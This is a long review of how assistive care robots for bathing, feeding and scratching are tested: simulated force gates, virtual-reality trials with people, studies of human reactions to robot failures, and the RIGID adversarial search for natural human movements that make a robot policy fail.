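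### Touching without washing

None of VoxPoser's 39 successes exceeded even the strictest force gate, but it completed few tasks, and most of those were simple touches. By the 3/n rule, zero harsh successes out of 39 only shows that their rate is below about 8%.

VoxPoser usually touched the correct region but often failed to complete the task. On the forearm, VoxPoser and the state machine each touched the correct region in 57 of 60 runs. The state machine completed the task in 54 of those runs and VoxPoser in 20. Across all regions, VoxPoser failed 101 runs, and in 68 of them the main cause was too little progress after contact. The robot kept moving but did not slide far enough to scrub or press far enough to push.

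He and colleagues say that VoxPoser's movements were often too weak for these tasks. But washing doesn't always need much force. The robot that King and colleagues built removed more than 96% of a patch of coloured sugar from each of four places on a person's limbs while pressing down with an average force of about 1 newton. The sideways forces were larger, averaging 2 to 3 newtons in each direction, because the hand was wiping back and forth. This is limited evidence about real baths, because powdered sugar comes off easily and the only participant was the paper's first author. Still, it suggests that VoxPoser lacked a proper wiping movement more than it lacked pressure.

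The recordings by Lakshmipathy and Pollard support the same conclusion. When clinicians washed people with what they considered mild pressure, the force readings were often too low to distinguish from noise, and some were below the sensors' 0.04 N detection limit. Requiring a minimum force for every wipe would therefore reject some skilled washing. For scrubbing, it makes more sense to require a minimum sliding distance or, better, to measure how much dirt is left.

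Some tasks, such as a firm massage or a lift, need a minimum force. *Opt2VLA*, a 2026 study of a humanoid robot that presses gently, firmly or strongly on request, sets a force band for each instruction and counts a run as a full success only if the force falls within that band. A similar rule for care would catch a robot that presses too lightly as well as one that presses too hard.

VoxPoser's results also show why low peak force is a poor goal on its own. A patient would have the discomfort of a robot touching their skin but would not get clean. The team suggest giving the robot a separate goal for making progress after contact, but they have not tested this.

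### Missing the target

π0.5 made no contact at all in 106 runs and touched the wrong region in 30. The other four runs failed for other reasons. Its single task success was also on the wrong region, which means that the ordinary success test accepted a touch in the wrong place. This was the only success among all three policies that the region check rejected.

This is weak evidence about general-purpose models in care. He and colleagues describe the test as a stress test of transfer to a new setting, because π0.5 had no extra training on bathing, on this person or on images from this simulator. Other researchers often give such models some extra training first. In *PolaRiS* (2025), a study that uses simulation to predict how robot policies perform in the real world, researchers briefly retrained every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from scenes and tasks that were not part of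 the test.

The simulator can also lower a score. *X2Real* (2026) recreated a real test scene in simulation and ran a policy trained only on real data. On one task, the policy succeeded in all real trials and in 80% of simulated ones. The paper attributes the remaining differences to the simulator, the robot's controller or image rendering. A gap of that size would not explain a score of zero, but the simulated scene closely copied a real one and did not involve washing a person.

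The result does support a narrower conclusion, that this version of π0.5 cannot do these tasks without further training. To find out whether it could learn them, researchers would have to retrain it on care demonstrations and repeat the 140 trials.

### If the simulated forces are wrong

The team calibrated the simulated forces against a manikin, but human skin and muscle may be softer or stiffer than the manikin's surface, and they vary between people. The team also did not systematically study how the results change with the anchor values K and D.

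The sweep gives a rough idea of how much such errors matter. If the simulator overstates every force by a factor of two, correcting it is equivalent to doubling the gate from 0.35 to 0.70. The state machine would then have 100 safe successes and only two that were too forceful. If the simulator understates every force by a factor of 1.75, correcting it is equivalent to lowering the gate to 0.20, which leaves 49 safe successes. The 56.4% figure is therefore only as reliable as the force calibration.

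Peak force is especially sensitive because it depends on a single moment. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a study of the gap between success and safety in other robot tasks, warns that the physics engine MuJoCo smooths out brief impacts. The size of a simulated peak therefore depends partly on the engine. Testers could repeat a few of the hardest contacts with shorter time steps to see whether the peaks change.

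Errors in the simulated forces matter less for VoxPoser's lack of progress, because progress depends mainly on how far the washcloth slid along the arm. The finding that gentle contact can be useless would probably hold even if the forces were wrong by a factor of two.

Excluding the uncalibrated upper arm doesn't change the ranking at the 0.35 gate either. Even if all 25 of the state machine's successes there were among its 79 safe ones, it would still have 54 safe successes in the remaining 100 runs, against 28 for VoxPoser. But the pooled totals don't show how many of the 23 overly forceful successes were on the upper arm, where the force scores are least reliable.

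### One body and 20 starts

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate for a single task. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 scrubs, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 30% to 70%. If it never exceeds the force gate in 20 scrubs, its true rate of exceeding the gate could still be as high as about 15%. The pooled results are more precise, but they average over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

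More runs would not make the results apply to more people, because every run uses the same body in nearly the same position, and that body never flinches, resists or reaches for the washcloth. Lakshmipathy and Pollard saw their volunteers move a great deal, both on purpose and in response to the washing. Such movement matters most for the state machine, because a single picture taken at the start would soon be out of date.

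The benchmark also omits pressure and shear, so a scrub with peak forces below the safety gate's limit could still damage fragile skin. A safety-gated success means only that the robot met three conditions in one simulated scene, not that the policy is ready to wash a patient.

Even so, robots also finish tasks unsafely in other scenes. *SafeStage* (2026) covers four policies that handle objects according to written instructions. In 23.9% of all runs, or 71% of the successful ones, the robot completed the task but broke a safety requirement. Many of the policies moved an object without first dealing with whatever it was supporting. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports a small trial with a physical arm in which 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe.

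## Letting real people meet the robot in virtual reality

The simulated patient in He and colleagues' bed bath simulation never moves on purpose. A real person leans towards the spoon, shifts in the chair or pulls an arm away, and designers can't program every movement in advance. Virtual reality lets a real person supply these movements to the simulation without being near a real robot.

### One tenth of a second in the headset

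In *Assistive VR Gym*, the participant wears a headset, holds a controller in each hand, and sits in a real wheelchair or lies on a real bed. Erickson and colleagues matched the virtual furniture to the real furniture. The program estimates the person's height from the headset's distance above the floor and adjusts the virtual body to fit. After that, the same loop runs ten times a second:

1. **Measure.** The headset gives the position and orientation of the head, and each controller gives those of a hand.
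2. **Pose the body.** The program calculates angles for the virtual body's 20 joints: three for the head, three for the waist and seven for each arm.
3. **Decide.** The control policy receives the same kinds of readings as in training, including where the person's head or arm is, and chooses the robot's next small movement.
4. **Show the result.** The physics engine moves the robot and calculates any contact. The participant sees this and reacts.

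The equipment tracks only the head and the two hands, so the program has to infer the rest of the pose. To find how far someone is leaning, it compares the position of the head with a fixed point at the waist:

lean = atan2(sideways distance from waist to head, height of head above waist)

The function atan2 computes an angle from two sides of a right-angled triangle. If the head is 60 cm above the waist and 10 cm to one side, the person is leaning about 9.5 degrees. People tend to turn their trunk a little when they look sideways, so the program assigns 30% of the head's turn to the waist and 70% to the neck.

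The arms are harder to pose because a controller provides only six numbers, three for the hand's position and three for its orientation, while the virtual arm has seven joints. Many arm poses fit the same six numbers, just as a person can keep a hand flat on a table and still swing the elbow up and down. The program picks one of these poses. Erickson and colleagues saw only minor errors, but they didn't measure the position of the elbow, which a robot needs to know to wash the arm.

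The policies needed no changes to cope with a moving person, because without memory they treat each moment as a new still pose.

### A torso that never varied

Erickson's team started with eight policies, one for each combination of two robots and four tasks: feeding, drinking, scratching an itch and bed bathing. The robots were the PR2, which has two arms but used only one at a time, and the Jaco, a single arm that can be attached to a wheelchair. All eight policies had learned on an average man and an average woman who held still.

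When members of the lab tried these original policies in virtual reality, the robots performed badly. In scratching and bathing, they often failed to bring the tool closer to the person. In later trials, the PR2 moved away from a participant it was supposed to wash, and the Jaco moved its arm behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the participant's arm.

The team traced the problem to the simulated people, who had only one torso height for each sex and never bent at the waist. For someone with a 60 cm torso, a 10-degree lean moves the head by about 10 cm, and a shorter torso also lowers the shoulders. The policies therefore received body positions that had never occurred in 50,000 rollouts. A neural network can produce almost any output for inputs so unlike its training data, which probably explains why the robots went the wrong way instead of missing by a few centimetres.

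To fix the problem, the team had the simulator choose a random torso height before each training rollout, from 50 to 70 cm for the man and from 44 to 64 cm for the woman, measured from the hip to the centre of the head. The simulator also set each of the three waist joints to a random angle between −10 and 10 degrees. The simulated person still did not move during the rollout. The team then trained eight revised policies with the same method and number of rollouts as before.

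The revised and original policies had about the same rewards and success rates on simulated people, so a developer relying on those scores would have had no reason to prefer either set. A simulated test with unusually short or tall torsos might have exposed the weakness, but someone would first have had to suspect that torso height mattered.

### Sixteen trials each

The formal study had eight able-bodied participants, four women and four men, aged 19 to 24. Each completed 16 trials of 20 seconds, which covered every combination of task, robot and policy version in a balanced random order. The researchers told participants what to achieve, such as drinking the water, but not how to move.

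Feeding and drinking counted as successful if at least 75% of the food or water reached the mouth. Scratching required 25 scratching motions near the itch, and bathing required the robot to wipe off at least 30% of the markers on the arm. Each simulation figure below comes from 100 rollouts.

| Task | Robot | Original, simulation | Original, real people | Revised, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
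| Feeding | PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Feeding | Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking | Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching | Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing | PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Bathing | Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **PR2** | **46%** | **50%** | **55%** |
| **Average** | **Jaco** | **46%** | **16%** | **37%** |

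With the original policies, both robots averaged 46% in simulation, but with people the PR2 reached 50% and the Jaco only 16%. The simulated averages therefore didn't predict which robot would perform better with people. Erickson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the robots' build and position. A program chose a good place for the PR2 to stand, while the Jaco had a fixed mounting point.

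The PR2 fed people more successfully than it fed the simulated person. One likely reason is that people can lean towards a spoon that stops short. For patients who can't lean, the lower success rate in simulation may better predict how well the robot would feed them.

### Reading the percentages

Each success rate for real people should come from eight trials, one per participant, so it should be a multiple of 12.5% before rounding. Three of the revised policies' figures are not: 45% for scratching with the PR2, 45% for feeding with the Jaco and 42% for drinking with the Jaco. Missing trials can't explain this, because a rate that rounds to 45% requires at least 11 trials and one that rounds to 42% requires at least 12.

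If each of these figures stands for three or four successes out of eight, the PR2's average would be 53% or 56% and the Jaco's between 34% and 41%. The overall improvement doesn't depend on the error, but the individual figures may be wrong.

The Jaco's success rate at feeding fell from 63% to 45%, which would mean only one or two fewer successes, and its average reward barely changed, from 37 to 36. This is too little evidence to conclude that the revised policy feeds people worse. Nearly all of the overall gain came from scratching with both robots and drinking with the Jaco. The Jaco's scratching changed most, from no successes in eight trials to five.

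That result also provides the clearest evidence of a gap between simulation and people. If the original policy had a true success rate of 48% with people, eight failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 190 studies. The PR2's zero successes at bathing are much weaker evidence, because with a true success rate of 13%, eight failures in a row would happen about a third of the time.

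The most disappointing result was in bathing, where the revised policies failed all 16 trials, although the average reward rose from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco. A robot that no longer moves away from the arm can earn more reward without washing it. Erickson and colleagues describe the revised policies' performance as reasonable on all four tasks, but the success rates don't support this for bathing.

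Participants also rated each policy from 1 to 7 on whether it had helped them, whether they felt comfortable, whether they would feel safe with a real robot like it, and whether it moved at a suitable speed. Averaged over all tasks, the revised policies scored significantly higher on the first three ratings. The original bathing policies scored only 1.2 for helping. The paper gives no separate bathing rating for the revised ones, so the improvement may have come entirely from the other tasks.

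The practice trials may also have favoured the revised policies. Participants had one practice trial before each task, always with a revised policy, so they could have learned to position themselves for that policy and then found the original harder to work with. Randomly ordering the scored trials wouldn't remove this advantage.

Afterwards, the team compared the simulated bodies with the participants. The participants' torsos measured 51 to 58 cm, and their heights differed significantly from the original fixed heights but not from the randomised ones (p = 0.29). A non-significant difference with only eight people can't show that the two distributions match. But the training range only needs to cover the people who use the robot, and it covered all eight with room to spare.

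The revised policies still assume that the person cooperates, and they had trouble with hard-to-reach spots, such as an itch under the arm. Researchers have since used the platform to check failures found by an automated search, including ones caused by how the person moves.

### What a headset can measure

Virtual reality is good at capturing where people hold their heads and hands, which the headset and controllers record, and those positions seem to carry over fairly well to reality. In *Virtual Reality for Safe Integration of Collaborative Robots*, Personeni, Danilovskii and Savescu (2026) compared a factory workstation with a virtual copy. In both, a person and a robot arm fitted gears onto a base and bolted on a cover. Cameras tracked the person's joints, and a standard posture assessment gave similar results in the two settings. The findings are preliminary, and the team has proposed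 a fuller experiment.

A simulator can log exactly when someone moves, but people in Personeni and colleagues' early tests worked more slowly in virtual reality and reported more mental load and physical effort. Some actions were noticeably harder, particularly those that normally rely on touch. Virtual reality should therefore be better for comparing how long two policies make people wait than for predicting how many seconds a real wash will take.

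In *Lessons From A Small-Scale Robot Joining Experiment in VR*, Higgins, Barron and colleagues (2023) had people and a robot arm build a small electrical circuit together. Each person held two lumps of conductive putty, and the robot pushed the two legs of a small light into them. Five people worked with a virtual arm and six others with a real one, and the same control code ran both arms.

| | Virtual robot | Real robot |
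|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 4 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average time | 477 s | 206 s |
| Standard deviation of the time | 503 s | 136 s |

The virtual task took more than twice as long on average, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Ratings of comfort, frustration and pleasantness also did not differ significantly. But with only 11 people, even a large difference could go undetected, so these results are not evidence that the two settings are equivalent.

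The most useful observation came from one person who worked with the real arm, which moved towards them unexpectedly and made them worry that it would poke them with the light's metal legs. Higgins and colleagues noticed that the real arm generally moved less smoothly than the virtual one. The virtual depth camera was perfect, but the real one gave noisy images, especially around the edges of objects, so the real arm sometimes misjudged where the putty was.

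The policies in *Assistive VR Gym* have a similar advantage, because they receive the positions of the person's joints from the simulator. A participant may therefore rate a virtual robot as safe because they have never seen it twitch. Higgins and colleagues recommend adding realistic sensor noise to the virtual robot. For a care robot, adding noise would also test whether people flinch when a washcloth jerks near their face.

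### When the averages match but the behaviour doesn't

Comparisons of trust show another problem. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to protect computer servers in two buildings from intruders and overheating, with patrol robots to warn them. Half worked on a real campus and half in a virtual copy of it, which they saw on a screen without a headset.

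Neither performance nor trust differed significantly between the groups. But people on the real campus mostly stayed in the monitoring room, while those at the screen patrolled more often. In the final trial, the real task was more physically demanding and the virtual one was more mentally demanding.

The two groups also trusted the robots for different reasons. People on campus trusted them partly because they could see them, and often wanted to check an alert themselves. People at the screen trusted the robots because the alerts had been accurate. Several people on campus described the robots as limited tools, and one called them "glorified security cameras", while people at the screen more often described them as assistants or teammates.

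A similar difference in behaviour could matter a great deal with a care robot. Two groups might give it the same trust score even though people in one group keep a hand near the washcloth, ready to push it away, while those in the other lie back. The robot would then encounter different arm positions in each group. Testers should compare both recorded movements and questionnaire averages between virtual and real trials.

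It is also unclear whether virtual reality makes people more or less comfortable than they would be with a real robot. Dallas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one, which suggests that virtual trials could exaggerate discomfort. The scare with the real arm in the circuit task suggests that they could understate it. In another comparison, trust didn't differ significantly between a headset, a screen and a real robot. Ratings from virtual reality are more useful for rejecting a policy people dislike than for approving one they like.

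### Touch, pain, fatigue and fear

In *Assistive VR Gym*, the participant feels nothing when the virtual washcloth touches the virtual arm. Even if the simulator calculates a force of 40 newtons, a participant who would normally pull away has no reason to. The robot also can't push the participant's real arm aside, so the virtual arm doesn't give way as a relaxed arm would. The calculated contact forces therefore leave out much of how people respond to being touched.

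This also limits what a comfort rating can mean. Someone can judge whether the robot came too close to their face or approached too fast, but not whether the cloth was too cold or the wipe too rough. They can't report pain either, so a high comfort rating in virtual reality doesn't show that a robot stays below the pain-onset threshold.

A 20-second trial is also too short to show fatigue. A patient may hold up an arm for the first minute of a wash but let it sink by the fifth. Longer sessions could reveal some of this, but holding controllers and wearing a headset are also tiring, so testers would have to separate the two kinds of fatigue.

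Real fear is probably the hardest thing to reproduce in virtual reality. A participant may duck when a virtual arm swings towards them, and the headset will record the movement, but they know no robot is there. Someone who has been injured before, or who doesn't understand what the robot is doing, may react much more strongly to a real one.

### After the robot makes a mistake

People behave differently after seeing a robot fail, which can affect the rest of the task. Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, studied this with a real two-armed robot that bagged groceries for 64 people. The robot handled 11 items, and the researchers made it fail with three of them.

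In one of the failures, the robot dropped a cereal box and needed help. In another, it damaged property, either by crushing a bag of crisps or by pushing the grocery bag onto the floor. In the third, it appeared to threaten the person, either by throwing a foam potato over their shoulder or by waving a cereal box close to them in sudden, erratic movements.

Half of the participants saw the dropped box first, and 26 of those 32 helped the robot. The other half saw it after the two more serious failures, and 19 of 32 helped. The difference was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.0497), so the true effect may be small. In the second group, 7 of 16 people helped after the floor incident, compared with 12 of 16 after the crushed crisps, but this difference was not significant.

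The effect of severity on trust was mixed. People who saw the bag pushed to the floor rated the robot as less predictable (5.4 out of 10, compared with 6.4 after the crisps) and less dependable (5.3 compared with 6.5), but their overall trust did not differ significantly. Morales Garza's thesis, *Failure Is an Option* (2018), which appears to describe the same experiment, lists severity and recency among the strongest influences on trust. I give that claim less weight because the later paper found few effects of timing and describes its statistics as informative but not conclusive.

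When the robot threw the potato or waved the box, 53 of the 64 participants visibly moved away. Yet their ratings of how safe they felt did not differ significantly between the types of failure. Everyone had seen one threatening failure, so the ratings don't show that people felt safe, but they do show that a questionnaire can miss reactions that are visible in people's movements.

These reactions may have been muted even though the robot was real. Only 17 participants fully believed that the failures were accidents, and one pointed out that university experiments are presumably safe. Reactions are likely to be even more muted in virtual reality.

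A person receiving care may be unable to move away from the robot, and may need to help it with the task. A dressing robot may depend on the person to lift an arm, and the person may stop doing so after the robot pulls too hard once. Testers would miss this problem if the simulated person cooperated equally well before and after a mistake. They could instead make the simulated person less cooperative after each rough contact, then measure whether the robot recovers or makes things worse.

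### Caregivers whom the robot misunderstands

In *When Robots Fail*, Klüber and Onnasch (2022) used virtual reality to study caregivers' tolerance for a robot's communication failures. Of 30 caregivers, 19 chose to stop trying, while the other 11 continued until they reached the maximum number of repetitions.

The robot varied its responses for 16 of the caregivers and kept them constant for 14. Caregivers rated the constant version somewhat more likeable, at about 3.9 on average compared with 3.2 for the varied version. The constant version didn't clearly make people more persistent, since 4 of 14 reached the maximum with it, compared with 7 of 16 with the varied version. Sixteen caregivers blamed the robot alone, 13 blamed both the robot and themselves, and one took all the blame.

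Klüber and Onnasch also compared two ways for a robot to explain past errors, such as getting lost and bringing a patient the wrong food. In one version, the robot blamed incomplete calibration and speech recognition. In the other, it said that it had trouble remembering directions and had been distracted. Average forgiveness was similar for both explanations, among both women and men.

This kind of test suits virtual reality because speech doesn't depend on touch. If many caregivers stop repeating a request that a robot doesn't understand, the safety of a washing robot shouldn't depend on someone repeating "stop". Testers should record how often the first request fails. The study's participants were caregivers, though, and a patient with a weak voice or dementia might give up sooner or never ask.

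### Adding touch brings back a robot

The obvious way to improve these trials is to let people feel the contact. Wearable devices can provide some sensation, but they add weight and can be uncomfortable. Another approach is to have a real robot hold an object where the person sees a virtual one, so that they touch the real object when they reach out.

This approach brings back the danger that virtual reality was meant to remove. *Safety for mobile encountered-type haptic devices in large-scale virtual reality* (Mortezapoor, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) analyses the risks of CoboDeck, a system in which a robot arm on a wheeled base follows a person around a large room. The headset blocks the person's view of the room, so they can't see the robot approach or avoid it.

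Four experts and the researcher who led the analysis identified more than 100 hazardous scenarios. For example, the person might turn suddenly, the system might misjudge where they are, or the object might come loose while the arm is moving. The team classed errors in locating the person or the robot as frequent, defined as 7 to 10 times in an hour of normal operation.

The base can travel at 3 m/s and brake at 3 m/s². From full speed, it needs one second and 1.5 metres to stop, even if it detects the person immediately. The robot can't keep its distance as a factory robot would, because it has to reach the right place before the person's hand does.

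Mortezapoor and colleagues added several safeguards. Foam bumpers 5 cm thick cover sensors that trigger an emergency stop, and several tracking systems check the robot's position. Except in emergencies, the robot folds its arm before it moves fast. An overseer watches the room and the screens and can stop the robot, but the team lists the overseer's mistakes among the hazards.

A device for testing bed baths could be much slower and stay beside the bed, but it would still have to press something against the participant's skin. If its tracking were off by 20 cm, a wipe meant for the shoulder could land on the neck, and the participant wouldn't see it coming. Testers would need the same force limits, emergency stops and hazard analysis as for a real washing robot, plus protection against mismatches between the virtual and real scenes.

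Higgins and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which shows the virtual robot within the person's view of the real room, so the person can still touch a real table and other objects. This would restore some sense of touch without adding a physical robot, but the virtual washcloth would still have no weight. A vibrating band could signal when contact begins, but the person couldn't tell from the vibration whether the pressure would be tolerable.

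### Who wears the headset

Erickson's participants were much younger than most people who need a care robot, and the study excluded anyone with a disability, a cognitive or visual impairment, or epilepsy. So a stroke patient with poor vision on one side couldn't have taken part, though they might react later than others to a spoon approaching from that side.

Research on social robots has a similar bias. *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler, 2026) reviews 33 studies that used virtual or augmented reality, published up to April 2025. Of nearly 1,100 participants, 616 were university students and just 42 were older adults. In 15 of the studies, participants did not interact with the robot. Only seven studies took physiological measurements, which might reveal stress that people don't report. The review doesn't cover robots whose main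 job is physical care.

Recruiting different participants would also require changing the equipment. Someone who can't grip a controller would need trackers strapped to their hands. The height estimate may be wrong for a person with a curved spine. A person who slumps sideways in a wheelchair could easily lean further than the 10 degrees in the revised training.

Calculating the arm's pose needs the most attention. If someone's elbow no longer straightens, the program might choose a virtual pose that the real arm can't reach, and the robot would then wash a virtual arm that is in the wrong place. An extra tracker on the upper arm would help locate the elbow. The program would also need the person's own joint ranges.

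## Searching for the human movements that make a robot fail

Eight people in headsets test a robot only on the movements they happen to make. Suppose a washing policy clamps the forearm whenever someone turns an elbow outwards to reach for the blanket. If none of the eight does that, the fault won't show up in the trials. Researchers can instead train a simulated person to search for movements that make the robot fail.

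### Why random trials are not enough

By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rare failure takes many random rollouts, and finding enough rare failures to study takes even more. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts, or once every 2,800 rollouts on average. A researcher might want roughly a hundred failures to sort them by cause, which would take about 280,000 rollouts on average.

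Failures that depend on several joints at once are especially hard to find by random sampling. Suppose a robot fails only when three of the person's joints are each in a particular tenth of their range. If the simulator draws the joint angles independently, this happens in one rollout in 1,000. If the failure depends on all seven joints of an arm, it happens in one rollout in 10 million. But a real person may take that pose every day, because people move their joints together when they reach for something.

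An alternative is to search for the worst case by training the simulated person to make the robot's reward as low as possible. But the person can then thrash about or hold the itchy arm out of reach, which will make almost any robot fail. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) points out that a policy may fail under a small movement designed to defeat it and still cope with much larger movements that people really make.

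### A price on strange movement

Their method, RIGID, makes the simulated person pay for moving strangely. The person learns to maximise

−(robot's reward) − λ × (distance from normal movement)

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. The table uses invented numbers to show how λ changes the scores of three possible movements. The simulated person learns the movement with the highest score.

| Movement | Robot's reward | Distance | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 10 |
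|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reach | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | **−1.0** |
| Elbow turned outwards | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | **−0.6** | −2.2 |
| Thrashing | −0.5 | 1.0 | **0.5** | −1.5 | −9.5 |

The search finds the turned elbow, which is the useful result, only when the penalty for strange movements is moderate. With no penalty, the simulated person thrashes. If the penalty is too high, they move normally and the robot does well.

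The distance comes from a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the searching person's movements from a set of reference movements. Training pushes its output D towards −1 for the reference movements and +1 for the others. If a movement has probability p in the reference set and q in the search, the best possible output is

D = (q − p) / (q + p)

The distance is the average of D² over the searching person's movements. A movement equally common in the search and the reference set adds nothing. One that is three times as common in the search has D = 0.5 and adds 0.25, and one that never occurs in the reference set adds 1. The person and the discriminator take turns training, so the discriminator keeps learning to recognise the person's latest movements.

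The team repeated the search with many values of λ between 0.00001 and 10, because no single value is the right one. They added more values wherever a small change in λ made the movement look much more natural. Each robot policy required 54 searches of about 5,800 rollouts, or roughly 310,000 rollouts. This took 648 processor-core hours, which is 18 hours on a 36-core machine.

### From 54 searches to one number

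Each search produces one point on a graph. The horizontal axis is naturalness, the share of the person's movements that the discriminator mistakes for reference movements. The vertical axis is the robot's loss of performance, which the team calculated by rescaling the robot's total reward so that −200 became 0 and −1,400 became 1. A reward of −800 therefore gives a loss of 0.5.

The outermost points form the frontier. For any point on it, no other search found a movement that was both more natural and worse for the robot. The area under the frontier summarises the policy in one number, and a smaller area means a more robust robot.

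Here are three invented policies, each with four points on its frontier:

| Naturalness | Loss, policy A | Loss, policy B | Loss, policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Area** | **0.78** | **0.43** | **0.43** |

The area is the sum of each strip's width times its average height. For policy A, this is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.78. Policies A and B perform equally well with a person who moves normally, but A gets much worse as soon as the person moves a little differently.

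B and C have the same area, but C is worse for patients because it loses twice as much performance as B at a naturalness of 0.8 and three times as much at 1.0. B loses more only with movements that hardly anyone makes. The area counts every level of naturalness equally, so testers should look at the right-hand side of the curve before comparing areas.

### An itch on the arm

The team tested RIGID on the itch-scratching task from *Assistive Gym*. The itch was in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and only the simulated person was given its location. The robot succeeded if it made useful contact for 25 of the 100 steps in a rollout.

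To create the normal person, the team trained a simulated person to cooperate with a robot, as in *Assistive Gym*, then froze the person's behaviour. They then trained a new robot policy to help that person, and it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. They used forty recordings of this pair as the reference movements.

RIGID then found many failures at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8, including some in which the robot hit the person's head. A tester who saw only the success rate would have had no warning of them.

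Neither a low reward nor a low success rate distinguishes a robot that never reaches the itch from one that hits the person. To search for clamping or bruising, a tester should replace the first term of the formula with the peak force on the body. The simulated person would then need realistic strength, because otherwise the search could raise the force by having them ram an arm into the tool.

### Checks with people

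He, Erickson and colleagues tested whether people could find worse failures than the search had. Eight novices interacted with the robot in virtual reality, and an expert, one of the authors, deliberately tried to make it fail. All their trials fell below the frontier, meaning that at any given level of naturalness, RIGID had found a movement that was worse for the robot.

The expert's experience also matched the difference in area between two policies that the team had trained in the same way from different random starts. The expert found the policy with the larger area easier to break. When the expert simply extended an arm, the robot began to rotate unstably.

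This is good evidence that the search beats a short manual effort, but weak evidence that it finds every failure. The novices had just watched three successful examples, and the researchers had asked them to make similar movements in their own way. A ninth person did try to cause trouble, but that tested only one person's idea of how to do it. The original search also missed failures that the team found when they measured distance with a statistical formula instead of a discriminator, although that version did worse in some cases.

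Another 15 novices judged whether movements with similar naturalness scores looked similar. They compared movements from RIGID and from the virtual reality trials with a reference recording, and saw little difference between the two. But the two movements appeared only as still images, so the judges could tell whether a pose looked ordinary but not whether the person had reached it with a jerk.

### Retraining on the failures

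The team also used the failures to improve the robot. They chose by hand the simulated people who had lowered the robot's reward most in the searches with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8. They then continued training the original policy, with these people in 15% of the rollouts and the normal person in the rest. For comparison, they tested two existing methods that expose a robot to more varied people.

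| Training method | Area (lower is better) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Three simulated people at once | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM, which learns to recognise a person's style of movement | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Standard, then retraining on found failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

Retraining reduced the area by a quarter without lowering the success rate. The three-person method also reduced the area, but the robot then failed in about one in six trials. PALM scored worse than standard training on both measures, although, according to the paper's text, the existing methods improve robustness.

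That contradiction may not mean much. Each method has only one reported area, with no margin of error, and the paper notes that the curves contain some randomness. The difference of 0.038 between PALM and standard training could come from the random starting point. The drop to 0.473 is more convincing because it is four times as large, but the result still needs to be repeated with several policies.

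An area of 0.473 also means that the retrained robot still lost nearly half of the measured range of performance, averaged over all levels of naturalness. Its perfect success rate does not cover the cases where it lost performance.

### Whose movements are natural

In this study, "natural" meant similar to the movements of one synthetic person, and the 40 reference recordings included no movements from real people. If the synthetic person never scratches their nose, the discriminator will classify nose-scratching as unnatural, and the search will avoid it. If they hold an arm in a way that no patient could, the search may report failures that no patient would cause. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

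The discriminator also has no memory, so it can't recognise a movement that is odd only in its timing. Someone who hesitates three times on the way to the robot, for example, still passes through ordinary poses. The measurements behind the naturalness score also include contact forces, according to the paper's appendix, so a hard blow from the robot could make a trial look unnatural even if the person had moved normally. That would push the most important failures towards the left of the curve.

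*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) addresses some of these problems. Ban, Nagai and colleagues trained a discriminator on recordings of six real people, with 12 demonstrations for each of two tasks. In one task, a robot helps a seated person stand up. When this task was recorded, a second person used two sticks in place of the robot's arms. The discriminator receives data only about the person's body, at two successive moments so that it can detect unnatural speed.

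Ban and colleagues used a discriminator to make a simulated person cooperate realistically, and they discarded unsuccessful attempts when they collected training examples for the robot. A tester could keep the discriminator but reward the simulated person when the robot does badly. The results would still be unreliable after a painful contact, because the recordings show people working with the robot and the team did not design the simulated person to react to arbitrary robot behaviour.

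### Mapping where success turns into failure

RIGID finds bad cases, but it doesn't show how close ordinary conditions are to them. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), a preprint from the company AgentAI, Kim maps the border between conditions where robot arms succeed at picking up objects and putting them down and conditions where they fail. The simulator varies up to eight conditions, including the object's mass, its friction and the error in the robot's joint angles.

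Kim began the search with 20,000 rollouts spread evenly over the conditions, half with each of two robots. For one robot, a Franka arm, he divided the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and kept those in which the robot succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. He then ran another 10,000 rollouts in that region, where the outcome is hardest to predict. All 30,000 rollouts took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

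A simple statistical model then learned to predict failure from the conditions. With the extra rollouts, its area under the curve rose from 0.754 to 0.780. This is a different curve from RIGID's, and here a larger area is better. The area is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. The gain is small, and part of it may come from having twice as much data on the Franka arm.

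Kim also gives a formula for the friction at which the Franka arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

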